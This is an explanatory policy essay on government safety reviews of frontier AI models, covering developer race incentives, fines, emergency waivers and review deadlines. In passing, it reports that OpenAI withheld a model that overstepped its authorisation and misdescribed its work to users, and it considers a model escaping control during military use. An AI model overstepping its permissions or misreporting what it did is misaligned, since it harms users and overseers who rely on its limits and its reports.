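Waiting for a review costs a developer most when a rival is about to launch. Suppose our company and one competitor both have new models ready on 1 May, and the law gives officials 30 days to test each model. The two models will earn $1 billion between them. If both companies launch on the same day, they split this evenly, but if one launches a month ahead, it gets $800 million and the other $200 million. Skipping the review also costs a company $100 million on average, because an untested model causes more accidents and lawsuits. With these invented figures, our company can expect to earn the following.

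| | Competitor waits | Competitor skips |
|---|---|---|
| Our company waits | $500 million | $200 million |
| Our company skips | $700 million | $400 million |

Whatever the competitor does, our company earns $200 million more by skipping review. The competitor faces the same figures, so both skip and each earns $400 million, although each would have earned $500 million if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty that cut the expected earnings from skipping by more than $200 million would make waiting the better choice for both, and each would then earn $500 million instead of $400 million.

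*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, in which each company chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety makes a disaster less likely if that company wins, but it also makes the company less likely to win. Each company therefore cuts its safety a little, and its competitors respond by cutting theirs. How far they go depends partly on how much they mind losing. A company that considers losing as bad as a disaster has much more reason to cut safety than one that would be content to see a rival win safely.

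*To regulate or not* (2019) models the race between AI developers as a series of development steps. Careful developers spend more at each step, while careless ones move faster but risk a disaster. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) summarises the model's results. When the danger is slight, speed is best for everyone and companies choose it. When the danger is great, companies are careful out of self-interest. In between, they would be better off being careful but race anyway, and regulation helps only in this middle range. Punishing every careless developer regardless of the danger can do harm by suppressing useful innovation.

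But in the 2019 model, a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. In reality, most of the harm would fall on other people, so regulation is useful in more cases than the model implies. A duty to submit to review is also milder than a ban on risky work. A developer that complies loses 30 days, so even a very large penalty needn't suppress much innovation, provided the developer can tell whether the rule applies to it.

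### How long a lead lasts

Leads in AI are short. The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of model capabilities, and it tracked which model ranked first from March 2023 to June 2026. GPT-4 held first place for 352 days. The 17 models that followed held it for a median of about seven weeks, and only four held it for more than 60 days. If a developer with a typical lead had to wait 60 days while its rivals didn't, one of them would overtake it before it could launch.

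Epoch counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, so meaningful leads probably last somewhat longer. The index also measures ability rather than sales, and many customers don't switch every time a new model ranks first.

A review does much less damage to the leading company if its competitors must also go through it. If a company finishes its model seven weeks before its competitor and both wait 60 days, it still launches seven weeks ahead. A company that waits alone can lose its lead, so its willingness to comply depends heavily on whether it expects the others to comply.

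Safety measures can also use up computing power without delaying anything. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A competitor without such monitoring could use that computing power for training or for serving customers.

### Company rules that bend to rivals

Developers have allowed for this pressure in their own safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for the company's most dangerous models. Section 4.3 lets OpenAI lower them in one area, such as hacking, if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other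 developer's.

The last condition stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to its rival's level, but it could still go most of the way. If its safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and the rival's rated 2, it could drop to 3. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the conditions were met. An internal safety group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership can decide without the group. The board can reverse leadership's decision. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

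The clause dates from April 2025. OpenAI said in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on legal compliance, that it would continue to use the Preparedness Framework. By August it was rewriting that framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*, so the clause may change.

Anthropic made a bigger change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect. The old policy matched levels of model ability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic had committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. It dropped that commitment from the new version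 and blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and by Epoch's count hardly any developer keeps a lead for long.

Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, according to TheZvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One of the people behind the policy change replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The same person accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving a different impression. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July, still had an appendix on "commitments related to competitors".

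A company can rewrite its own promise just when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage to a rival. It can't change a law on its own, though it can lobby against one.

### When developers held back anyway

Companies sometimes give up a launch when no law requires it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it told users about its work. Jain said that a model that persists when it meets an obstacle is more useful but also more likely to overstep its instructions.

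The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 hurt OpenAI. It came a day before the company's annual developer conference, and Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before. It later said that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it hadn't known whether other labs applied similar standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

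So the race model is too simple, at least for companies whose leaders care about more than the next month's revenue. But GPT-6.1 is not a very hard test of whether a developer will delay a release. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so it still had a current flagship. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, since businesses can't safely let it work on their files unsupervised. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also under scrutiny after a series of incidents, and that its president was expected at the White House the next day. We know much less about what a developer would do with a model that its customers love but that endangers other people.

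*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) found that, in an idealised race, developers could sometimes make one another act safely by rewarding careful competitors and punishing careless ones. In practice, they would first have to know how careful their competitors were. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have asked for shared standards so that companies that take more precautions don't fall behind. InfoCom reports that they didn't say how anyone would enforce the standards. They also want to base the limits partly on how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published on that measure.

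### How large a fine has to be

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in 1968. In his account, people break a rule when they expect to gain more than they expect to lose. Waiting for a review therefore pays when

q × F > G

where q is the chance of punishment, F is the penalty and G is the gain from skipping the review.

To put numbers on this, take a developer larger than our company and make four assumptions.

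- Its revenue is $65 billion a year.
- Launching without waiting for a 30-day review raises its revenue by 5% during those 30 days.
- The increase then disappears.
- All of the extra revenue is profit.

The gain G is then $65 billion × 5% × 30/365, or about $267 million. The table compares it with three penalties: the $1 million a day in several American proposals, the $10 million a day that the FRONTIER Act would impose for defying an emergency order, and the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover.

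| Penalty | Total for 30 days | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day | $30 million | Too small even if punishment is certain |
| $10 million a day | $300 million | 89% |
| 3% of yearly turnover | $1.95 billion | 14% |

A fine of $1 million a day would cost this developer about a ninth of what it gained, so it could treat the fine as a fee for launching early. On the same assumptions, such a fine could deter only companies with revenue below $7.3 billion. A percentage fine grows with the company, so the 14% applies to companies of any size. The June House draft set a maximum of $1 million "per violation per day", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A regulator could reach $267 million by finding nine violations, but a company that skips one review has arguably committed only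 one.

The 14% would fall to 7% if computing costs took half of the extra revenue, because the gain would then be $134 million. How long the customers stay matters much more. If the 5% increase lasted a year, it would be worth $3.25 billion, and the company would come out ahead even if it were certain to pay the EU's maximum fine of $1.95 billion. The gain exceeds the fine after 219 days. The 3% is also a maximum, so a company might expect to pay less. If it expected to pay a tenth of the maximum, the fine would be $195 million, which is less than its gain in the first month.

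The chance of punishment depends on how a company avoids review. If it openly skips the review, everyone can see the launch, but officials still have to act and win in court. If it deceives the reviewers, someone must first discover the deception. If a quarter of such deceptions were discovered and half of those led to the full 3% fine, the chance of punishment would be 12.5%, slightly too low to deter.

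Customers could in theory punish a company more severely than any regulator. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) assumes that a developer caught ignoring safety earns nothing, because nobody will adopt its product. This seems optimistic for AI, since the users in Jackson's article threatened to leave OpenAI because it had delayed a model.

### What Boeing kept from its regulator

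Aircraft makers can't sell a new airliner to American airlines until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified it, so Boeing couldn't respond to competition by skipping the review of its 737 MAX. Competitive pressure instead affected what the FAA learned about the plane.

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with engines that burned much less fuel. Boeing was considering an entirely new aircraft, which would have taken years longer. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing gave up the new design and offered a 737 with new engines.

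Airlines wanted their existing 737 pilots to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. But the MAX's larger engines sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the nose down without pilot input. In 2016 it extended the system to low-speed flight.

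Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about this change. The group left MCAS out of its report and required only computer-based training, and pilots' manuals didn't explain the system. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

The FAA was poorly placed to notice the gap because it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. In a 2016 company survey, later released by a House committee, 39% of respondents who did this work said they had perceived undue pressure. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

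In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor on each of two aircraft triggered MCAS, which repeatedly forced their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the MAX worldwide.

In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. Most of this was compensation, with $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, about what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. By Becker's formula, a fine equal to the gain deters only if punishment is certain. Prosecutors later concluded that Boeing had breached the settlement. In 2025 they reached a second agreement worth about $1.1 billion, including another $243.6 million in fines, and a judge dismissed the charge that November.

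The grounding cost Boeing far more, around $20 billion by common estimates. With a saving of $243.6 million, the deception made financial sense only if the chance of such a loss was below about 1.2%. Nobody at Boeing is known to have made this calculation. The people who dealt with the FAA were trying to win a training decision and meet a deadline. A crash probably seemed remote to them, and even an enormous penalty can't deter people who never expect to face it.

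A strict licensing law for AI could push developers in the same direction. Once a company can't launch without approval, it gains most by influencing what the reviewers learn, which is easier if its own staff or a verifier it hired does the testing.

### When managers expect to win everything

Some managers may expect an early launch to bring much more than the temporary gain in sales assumed so far, such as lasting control of a market or a model that helps build its successors so quickly that nobody can catch up. Suppose the managers of the $65 billion developer value such a lead at $1 trillion and think that skipping one review raises their chance of getting it by one percentage point. The expected gain is then $10 billion, five times the EU's maximum fine, so they would skip the review even if they were certain to be fined.

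Raising the fine helps only up to a point, because no company can pay more than it has. A company that wins the race can afford almost any fine, and one that expects to collapse if it loses has little more to lose from a fine. Shareholders also bear the fine, while the managers who chose to skip review may keep their jobs and their reputation for winning. Some managers may sincerely believe that a less careful rival would otherwise win, and so may regard the fine as the price of doing the right thing. Non-monetary sanctions, such as an order to withdraw the model, would be harder to dismiss.

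Little evidence suggests that releasing a model a month early brings lasting dominance. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for almost a year, and its rivals still caught up. But deterrence depends on whether managers believe an early release brings dominance. The case for a decisive advantage is stronger when a company uses a model to speed up its own research. The company doesn't need to release that model, so a regulator is also less likely to find out that it skipped a review.

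## How can a government set its own review aside in an emergency?

Fines only work on developers, but the government that runs a review can also set it aside. Company C from the first section got its review shortened because hackers were shutting down hospitals. Suppose our company is in the same position, with a 30-day review that began on 2 May and a launch planned for 1 June. If the attacks start on 10 May, officials still have 22 days of testing left, but the hospitals want the model immediately.

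The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic stopped a model and did not waive a review, so it is not a precedent for waiving one. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would also only stop models. None of the main bills before Congress is known to include a power to waive a review, so the president would have to find that power elsewhere.

### Five legal means

The most orderly way is to use a waiver written into the review law. The EU's AI Act has one for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which it regulates separately from general-purpose models. National authorities may allow such a system into use for exceptional reasons such as public security, but only for a limited period while the normal assessment continues. In urgent cases the police may start using a system without permission, but they must apply for it without undue delay and, if refused,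 stop at once and discard the results.

A national-security exemption covers a kind of activity whether or not there is an emergency, so it doesn't lapse when an emergency ends. The AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

The president can also declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which doesn't define "emergency". A declaration only lets the president use powers that Congress has put in other laws, and he has to name the ones he is using. It would suspend our company's review only if Congress had tied a waiver to such a declaration.

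The Defense Production Act lets the president make a company put certain orders ahead of its other business if he considers this necessary or appropriate for national defence. The Act counts protecting critical infrastructure as national defence, so he could probably order our company to supply the hospitals. The Act doesn't expressly let him suspend other laws, but it protects companies from damages and penalties for what they do to comply with an order. Our company could then argue that it can't be fined for skipping the last 22 days of the review.

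Finally, the government can announce that it won't enforce the law. A 2024 statute required the Chinese company ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business by 19 January 2025, or American app stores would have to drop the app. The statute allowed one extension of up to 90 days. The Supreme Court upheld the statute two days before the deadline. President Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days and extended that instruction four times, until the owners completed a deal a year later. No court stopped him, since judges rarely review a decision not to prosecute.

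| Legal means | Who decides | On what finding | For how long | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver in the review law | The official whom the law names | Whatever the law requires | Whatever the law allows | Depends on the law |
| National-security exemption | Usually the agency that wants the model | That its activity falls within the exemption | No limit | Almost nobody, because the facts are secret |
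| Declared national emergency | President | That an emergency exists, which the Act doesn't define | One year, renewable without limit | Congress, through a law the president can veto; courts rarely intervene |
| Defense Production Act order | President, or an agency acting for him | That it is necessary or appropriate for national defence | No fixed limit, though Congress must periodically renew the Act | Mainly the company that receives the order |
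| Non-enforcement | President or Justice Department | None | As long as the administration likes | Almost nobody, though a later administration can usually still seek fines for five years |

Congress can't keep a review intact in an emergency just by leaving a waiver out of the law. Without one, a president who badly wants a model released will probably choose non-enforcement, which needs no finding and has no end date. Officials could also rush the tests. MeriTalk's account of the American AI Security Act mentions no minimum amount of testing. If the NSA declared itself satisfied on day eight, the review would end without a waiver.

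### How long emergencies last

President Carter declared a national emergency over the Iran hostage crisis in November 1979. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every president since then has renewed the declaration. More than 40 national emergencies were in force in 2025, and most served as the legal basis for sanctions.

The 1976 Act was supposed to prevent this. It ends each emergency after a year unless the president renews it, and it requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end it sooner. But renewal takes only a short notice, and Congress did not vote on ending an emergency until 2019. The original Act let the two chambers end an emergency on their own, but after a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress had to change the procedure so that the president could veto the result. Trump vetoed two attempts to end his 2019 emergency at the Mexican border.

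In April 2015 President Obama declared a national emergency over malicious cyberattacks from abroad, and he and his successors renewed it every year for at least a decade. If an AI law had let presidents waive reviews during any declared emergency over cyberattacks, they could have waived every review in that period, even when no unusual attack was under way.

### When waiting costs lives

Suppose the attacks on hospitals cost society $50 million a day, and our company's model would let defenders prevent half of that. Waiting another 22 days would cost $550 million. If the worst disaster the model might cause would cost $100 billion, as in the earlier example, those 22 days of testing would have to cut its probability by at least 0.55 percentage points to be worth the wait, which is more than half the risk if it started at 1%. Officials who insisted on the full 22 days would probably be making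 a mistake, and some patients might die because of it.

The same figures don't justify a public launch on 10 May. Only the hospitals' security teams need the model, and with public access the hackers could use it to look for new flaws. Releasing it to a few hundred vetted defenders would bring most of the benefit at much less risk, and the testers could continue the review in the meantime.

Covid-19 vaccines are the best evidence that an emergency exception can save lives. The United States authorised the first one in December 2020 and gave it full approval in August 2021. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths worldwide in their first year. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on a model of how the disease would have spread without vaccines, but even a small fraction of that number would be a very strong argument against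 waiting for full approval.

### Hydroxychloroquine and the vaccines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the Covid-19 vaccines under the same legal power it had used nine months earlier for an ineffective drug. On 28 March 2020 it authorised two established malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and the related chloroquine, for emergency use against Covid-19. President Trump had repeatedly promoted them, and critics accused the agency of putting politics ahead of science, according to The Nation Thailand's *FDA revokes emergency authorization for antimalarial drugs touted by Trump* (2020).

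The law requires much less than the usual proof. The FDA needs only to find it "reasonable to believe" that a product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA (2020) listed its original evidence in the letter and memo that ended the authorisation: laboratory experiments, a brief report on 100 patients in China, and a French study of 20 patients whose comparison group wasn't randomly assigned. It also had some sensible reasons to act, because doctors knew the drugs' side effects well and were already prescribing them so widely that it was hard to secure enough for trials and for patients with other diseases.

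The FDA revoked its authorisation of hydroxychloroquine after 79 days. A large randomised trial had found that the drug didn't reduce deaths, shorten hospital stays or keep patients off ventilators, and doctors were reporting serious heart problems. The agency's pharmacologists had also re-examined the laboratory studies behind the authorisation. They concluded that the recommended doses would leave too little free drug in the lungs to affect the virus, and that doses high enough to work would be too toxic. A slower review in March might have found this dosing problem before the drug was authorised.

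The mistake was limited because the exception was narrow. The authorisation covered only hospital patients who weighed at least 50 kilograms and couldn't join a clinical trial. FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Revocation of the Emergency Use Authorization* (2020) adds that the agency had a duty to keep reviewing the evidence and preferred that patients take the drugs in a trial. If every patient had received the drugs, there would have been no comparison group to show that they didn't work.

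Almost everyone involved in the decision worked for the same government. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), another federal agency, requested the authorisation and later asked the FDA to revoke it. Rick Bright, who had led BARDA, objected that some of the imported doses came from factories in India and Pakistan that the FDA hadn't inspected. The FDA said it had tested samples and that they met its standards. Associated Press' *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020) reports that Bright was seeking reinstatement after a transfer to another agency.

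For the Covid-19 vaccines, the FDA decided in advance what evidence it would accept. In October 2020 it published guidance asking for a large trial in which at least half the participants had been followed for two months after their last dose. The White House had held up the guidance for about two weeks because the guidance ruled out an authorisation before the November election. Pfizer then applied with results from a trial of about 44,000 people, in which its vaccine was 95% effective. A panel of outside experts discussed the data in public, and the FDA authorised the vaccine three weeks after the application.

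The FDA gave up some months of follow-up for the vaccines but still required a large trial, whereas it authorized hydroxychloroquine without one. Officials could treat our company's model like the vaccines by finishing the automated tests of dangerous abilities, which can take days, and postponing slower work such as studies of how much the model helps real people with dangerous tasks. But while the FDA could tell hospitals to stop using hydroxychloroquine after 79 days, nobody could take back the model's weights if our company had published them under an emergency waiver.

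### The Navy's sonar exercises

In the dispute that ended in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the supposed emergency was a court order. The US Navy had planned 14 training exercises off southern California between February 2007 and January 2009, using sonar loud enough to disturb whales. It wrote a shorter assessment instead of a full impact statement under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The assessment predicted about 170,000 disturbances of marine mammals but concluded that the effects weren't significant. Environmental groups sued. In January 2008 a federal judge allowed the exercises to continue if the Navy took precautions, such as switching the sonar off when a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards.

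Within days, President Bush exempted the exercises from a coastal protection law, which he could do by finding them in the "paramount interest" of the United States, and a White House environmental council declared "emergency circumstances" and let the Navy follow special arrangements in place of the usual NEPA process. The judge said there was no emergency, because the Navy had planned its exercises long before and could have foreseen that it might lose in court. An appeals court agreed with her.

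The Supreme Court lifted the two precautions the Navy had challenged. It held that the need for realistic training plainly outweighed the harm to the animals and to the people who studied them. It didn't decide whether the emergency was real. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out in her dissent that the council had relied on the Navy's account without hearing from the other side.

An AI agency could create an emergency in the same way. If the NSA left our company's model untouched for 25 days, it could then call the lack of time an emergency and waive the rest of the review. The sonar case also suggests that judges will be reluctant to overrule the military once it says national security is at stake. Still, the sonar exceptions covered 14 specific exercises with a known end date, and the Navy had agreed to finish a full impact statement by then.

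### An energy emergency

On 20 January 2025 President Trump declared a national energy emergency. In April the Interior Department used the declaration to shorten environmental reviews for oil, gas, coal, uranium and other projects on federal land. An assessment that could take a year would take about 14 days, and a full impact statement that took two years would take about 28 days. Companies had to ask for the faster procedure.

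The department first used it for the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah and finished the review in 11 days. This may have been reasonable, since a company had mined the site before and the new owner planned to disturb only about three acres of new land.

But the United States had produced more crude oil in 2024 than any country ever had. The energy emergency declaration also left wind and solar power out of its definition of energy, though a country desperately short of energy would have reason to include them. The Senate voted down a resolution to end the emergency, and in May 2025 fifteen states sued, arguing that no emergency existed.

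The emergency caused by the hospital attacks ends when the hospitals are running again, but the energy declaration set no level of production or prices at which its emergency would end. The faster procedure therefore became a change in environmental policy that Congress hadn't voted for. If Congress thinks reviews take too long, it can shorten them for everyone, as it did in 2023.

### When the government is the user

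The government can also use an unreviewed model itself. The July text of the FRONTIER Act makes this easier, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government".

Suppose the Defense Department uses a company's model to attack a foreign network, and the attack spreads to American hospitals and causes $2 billion in damage. If the operation is lawful, the bill doesn't count the risk of that damage as catastrophic. The company could leave it out of its safety framework, the outside verifier could ignore it, and the Commerce Secretary couldn't base an emergency order on it. The bill would still cover the risks the model poses when others use it.

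It's less clear what happens if the model escapes while soldiers are using it. The developer could argue that this risk also came from lawful federal activity. The U.S. House text separately requires developers to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model, with no exception for government use. But if the escape happens on a classified network, the developer may never hear about it and so couldn't report it. The bill might not apply at all to a model that a federal laboratory trained for its own use, since it regulates entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce".

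There are good reasons for some exclusion. Armed forces plan to cause harm on a scale that would count as a catastrophe in any other setting, and a private verifier can't judge a secret operation. But a verifier could still check whether a model stays under its user's control, which the military also needs to know. A narrower exclusion could exempt only harm that the government intends, so that the bill still covers accidents and model escapes.

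As written, the exclusion would leave government use mostly to the agencies' own rules, which they can also set aside. A memo of 9 January 2026 from the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that may waive any requirement not set by statute. In the memo, War Secretary Pete Hegseth lists "test and evaluation" among the possible blockers. He wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and tells staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He also accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

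Hegseth repeated in a speech that the department would treat obstacles such as testing as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The board can't set aside what Congress has required, so Congress has to put a test in a statute to protect it from the board. Courtney notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the defence authorisation act for 2026 set binding rules on matters such as cybersecurity frameworks for AI.

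In June, the president moved partway back towards testing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to make the most advanced models available to national-security staff "without delay", but it also requires "rigorous" measures, including testing and evaluation. It gives officials until early October to submit standard test methods and provides for a classified annex, though nobody can enforce any of it in court.

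Outside readers disagree about the memorandum. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, says it only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads it together with the executive order of 2 June as a turn towards caution. Both views have some support in the text. It requires testing, but it doesn't say that a model must pass before anyone uses it, and the people who decide how much testing is enough are also under orders to hurry.

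### Is a rival's progress an emergency?

Hegseth's memo justifies wartime risk-taking by citing a race that will last "for the foreseeable future". President Biden also declared a formal emergency over this kind of rivalry in August 2023, citing the progress of "countries of concern" in sensitive technologies, including AI, and naming China. He used it to restrict American investment in China and waived no safety rules, but a later president could cite the same threat for a different purpose.

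The argument for a waiver is that a lead in AI might decide a war or deter one. If a rival's advantage becomes visible only when it attacks, it will be too late to catch up. A review that slows one side but not the other could then reduce the safety of the people it is meant to protect.

How much a waiver would help depends on what the review delays. CAISI estimated in July that a leading Chinese model was about six months behind. A 30-day review of every American model would shrink that gap to about five months. The gap wouldn't keep shrinking with each review, because developers can train the next model while officials test the last one. The American armed forces wouldn't have to lose any time, since officials get the model at the start of the review. An early public release could even help Chinese rivals, who could study the model's answers or, if the weights were public, copy it.

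The argument is stronger against a review of internal deployment, where delays could add up from one model to the next. It would also be stronger if China were ahead.

Governments are often wrong about rivals, too. In the late 1950s American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union might soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and fear of a "missile gap" helped drive a large American build-up. In September 1961 a new estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. The people who had warned of a gap had little information and thought it safer to assume the worst, so they weren't necessarily dishonest. Officials are likely to judge a secret Chinese laboratory the same way.

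Even with perfect information, nobody could say when an emergency based on the AI race with China was over. It would continue whether the United States had to catch up or protect its lead. Even a halt to all Chinese AI research wouldn't settle the matter, because China could start again in secret. Every frontier model helps in the race, so the exception would cover every model the review was written for. China could use American waivers as a reason to drop its own safety checks, and Washington could then cite that as further proof of the emergency.

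A specific event within the rivalry with China differs from the rivalry as a whole because officials can identify when it began, what the threat is and who needs a defence. If Chinese hackers stole a model's weights and began using them against the power grid, officials would have a good reason to give an unreviewed model to the people defending the grid. That reason would lapse once those people had fixed the flaws in their systems.

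### Making an exception end

An exception is bounded if anyone can tell in advance what will end it and it ends without a new decision; otherwise it is open. By this test, the drug authorisation was only partly bounded, because it lasted until the FDA chose to revoke it. The national emergencies are open in practice, because a president can renew them without showing that an emergency still exists.

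Suppose the law that covers our company lets the president waive a review "in the interest of national security". On 10 May he could cite the hospitals and let the company launch to everyone. In July he could cite China and waive the review of its next model. He would not need evidence for either decision, and the testers would have no reason to finish their work.

A limited waiver clause could require the Commerce Secretary to find in writing that a specific attack is under way, that this model would help to stop it, and that models already on sale wouldn't be enough. Vetted defenders could then have the model on 11 May. Testing would continue, the public launch would still wait until 1 June, and the company couldn't publish the weights under the waiver. If the tests revealed a danger worse than the attack, the Secretary would have to withdraw the defenders' access. The waiver would lapse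 after 30 days unless the Secretary made a new finding based on the facts at that time.

Much of this wording could come from FRONTIER's rules for emergency orders, which also expire unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The White House's June memorandum also limits an exception. It tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly defy its policies, and any waiver of that rule can last at most a year. The head of the agency must personally report the waiver in writing within 30 days. Keeping such a company as a supplier therefore requires a stricter procedure than the one Hegseth's memo sets for the Barrier Removal Board to waive a non-statutory test.

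If the waiver had too many conditions for a president to use it in time, the president would go back to not enforcing the review requirement. The finding should be short enough to write in an afternoon, and any court challenge should come after the defenders have the model. A judge who later found that there had been no attack could end the waiver, and our company could cut off access the same day, because the model would still be running on our servers.

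## What should happen when the review period runs out?

Testers may not finish within the 30 days, which is a more ordinary problem than an attack on hospitals during a review. Suppose our company's review began on 2 May and the company still has no answer on 1 June. The law's expiry rule determines whether it can launch the model that morning.

The American AI Security Act would let a model launch when the review period runs out, unless the NSA had used the single extension described in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. A prior-approval rule would make the model wait until officials approved it. A compromise would let officials extend the review only if they put their reasons in writing.

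| Expiry rule | Our company on 1 June, with no decision | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| Release by default | May launch | The company, and any official who wants the model out without signing for it |
| No release until a decision | Must wait | The company's rivals, and any official who wants to block it without giving reasons |
| Extension on written grounds | Must wait if officials have given valid reasons; otherwise may launch | Officials, if they can extend repeatedly or for any reason |

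Release by default gives our company a reason to cooperate slowly. If the testers ask on 10 May how its filters work and the company replies on 28 May, it has used up 18 of their 30 days. The law could pause the review period while a developer owes an answer, but officials could then prolong the review by asking for documents they don't need.

Under prior approval the company would answer the same day, but a rival could gain by delaying the review. The rival might send officials an alarming report about the company's model on 31 May, which could take them weeks to check.

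The United States has tried both rules for new chemicals. Under a 1976 law, a manufacturer had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency 90 days before making a new chemical, and could generally go ahead if the agency did nothing. In 2016 Congress required the agency to reach a finding on each new chemical before it could be made. If the agency misses the 90-day limit now, the manufacturer gets its fee back but must keep waiting. Congress's auditors reported in 2023 that the agency had missed most of its deadlines since the change, partly because of poor workforce planning. A chemical can no longer reach the market just because the agency didn't review it in time, but the agency's shortage of staff now delays manufacturers.

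### The case for release by default

In August 2026 De Mooy argued for a fixed maximum review period, with the model released when it ends. She pointed to the GPT-5.6 preview, in which nobody had defined when the review period started, what would justify an extension or what would happen when time ran out. She thinks officials who want to restrict a model for longer should have to name the law that lets them and state their grounds.

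Under De Mooy's proposal, officials could still choose among five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a time-limited delay to gather more evidence, and restriction under a named law. They would have to explain their choice in writing, based on published standards. On 31 May the testers could delay our launch by two weeks, provided they explained what evidence they still needed.

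If a developer can release its model when the review period runs out, the consequences of a late review fall on the government, which decides how many testers to hire. Officials also can't block a model by saying nothing.

But officials who haven't finished testing a model may lack the evidence they need to restrict it. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, for example, an emergency order requires at least a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

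This matters less if officials can stop the model later. Suppose the testers need 15 more days, the model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model would do $1 billion of damage a month for as long as people could use it. If our company launches on its own servers on 1 June and officials shut the model down on 16 June, the expected damage is 1% of $500 million, or $5 million. On the earlier figures, a 15-day delay would cost society $25 million, so launching makes sense. If the company publishes the weights instead and people use copies for two years, the expected damage is 1% of $24 billion, or $240 million, so waiting is clearly better.

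A company can shut down a model that runs on its own servers, but a terrorist who got help with a pathogen before the shutdown can still use that help. Even for these models, automatic release when the review period runs out is hard to defend unless the testers have at least finished checking for the worst dangers.

The FDA already applies different expiry rules at different stages. A company that wants to test a new drug on people may generally start 30 days after it applies, unless the agency objects. To sell the drug, it must wait for approval. A trial has a limited number of patients, and doctors watch them closely, so the agency can stop it before many people are hurt. An AI law could likewise let a company deploy a model on its own servers once the review period runs out, but make it wait for a decision before publishing the weights.

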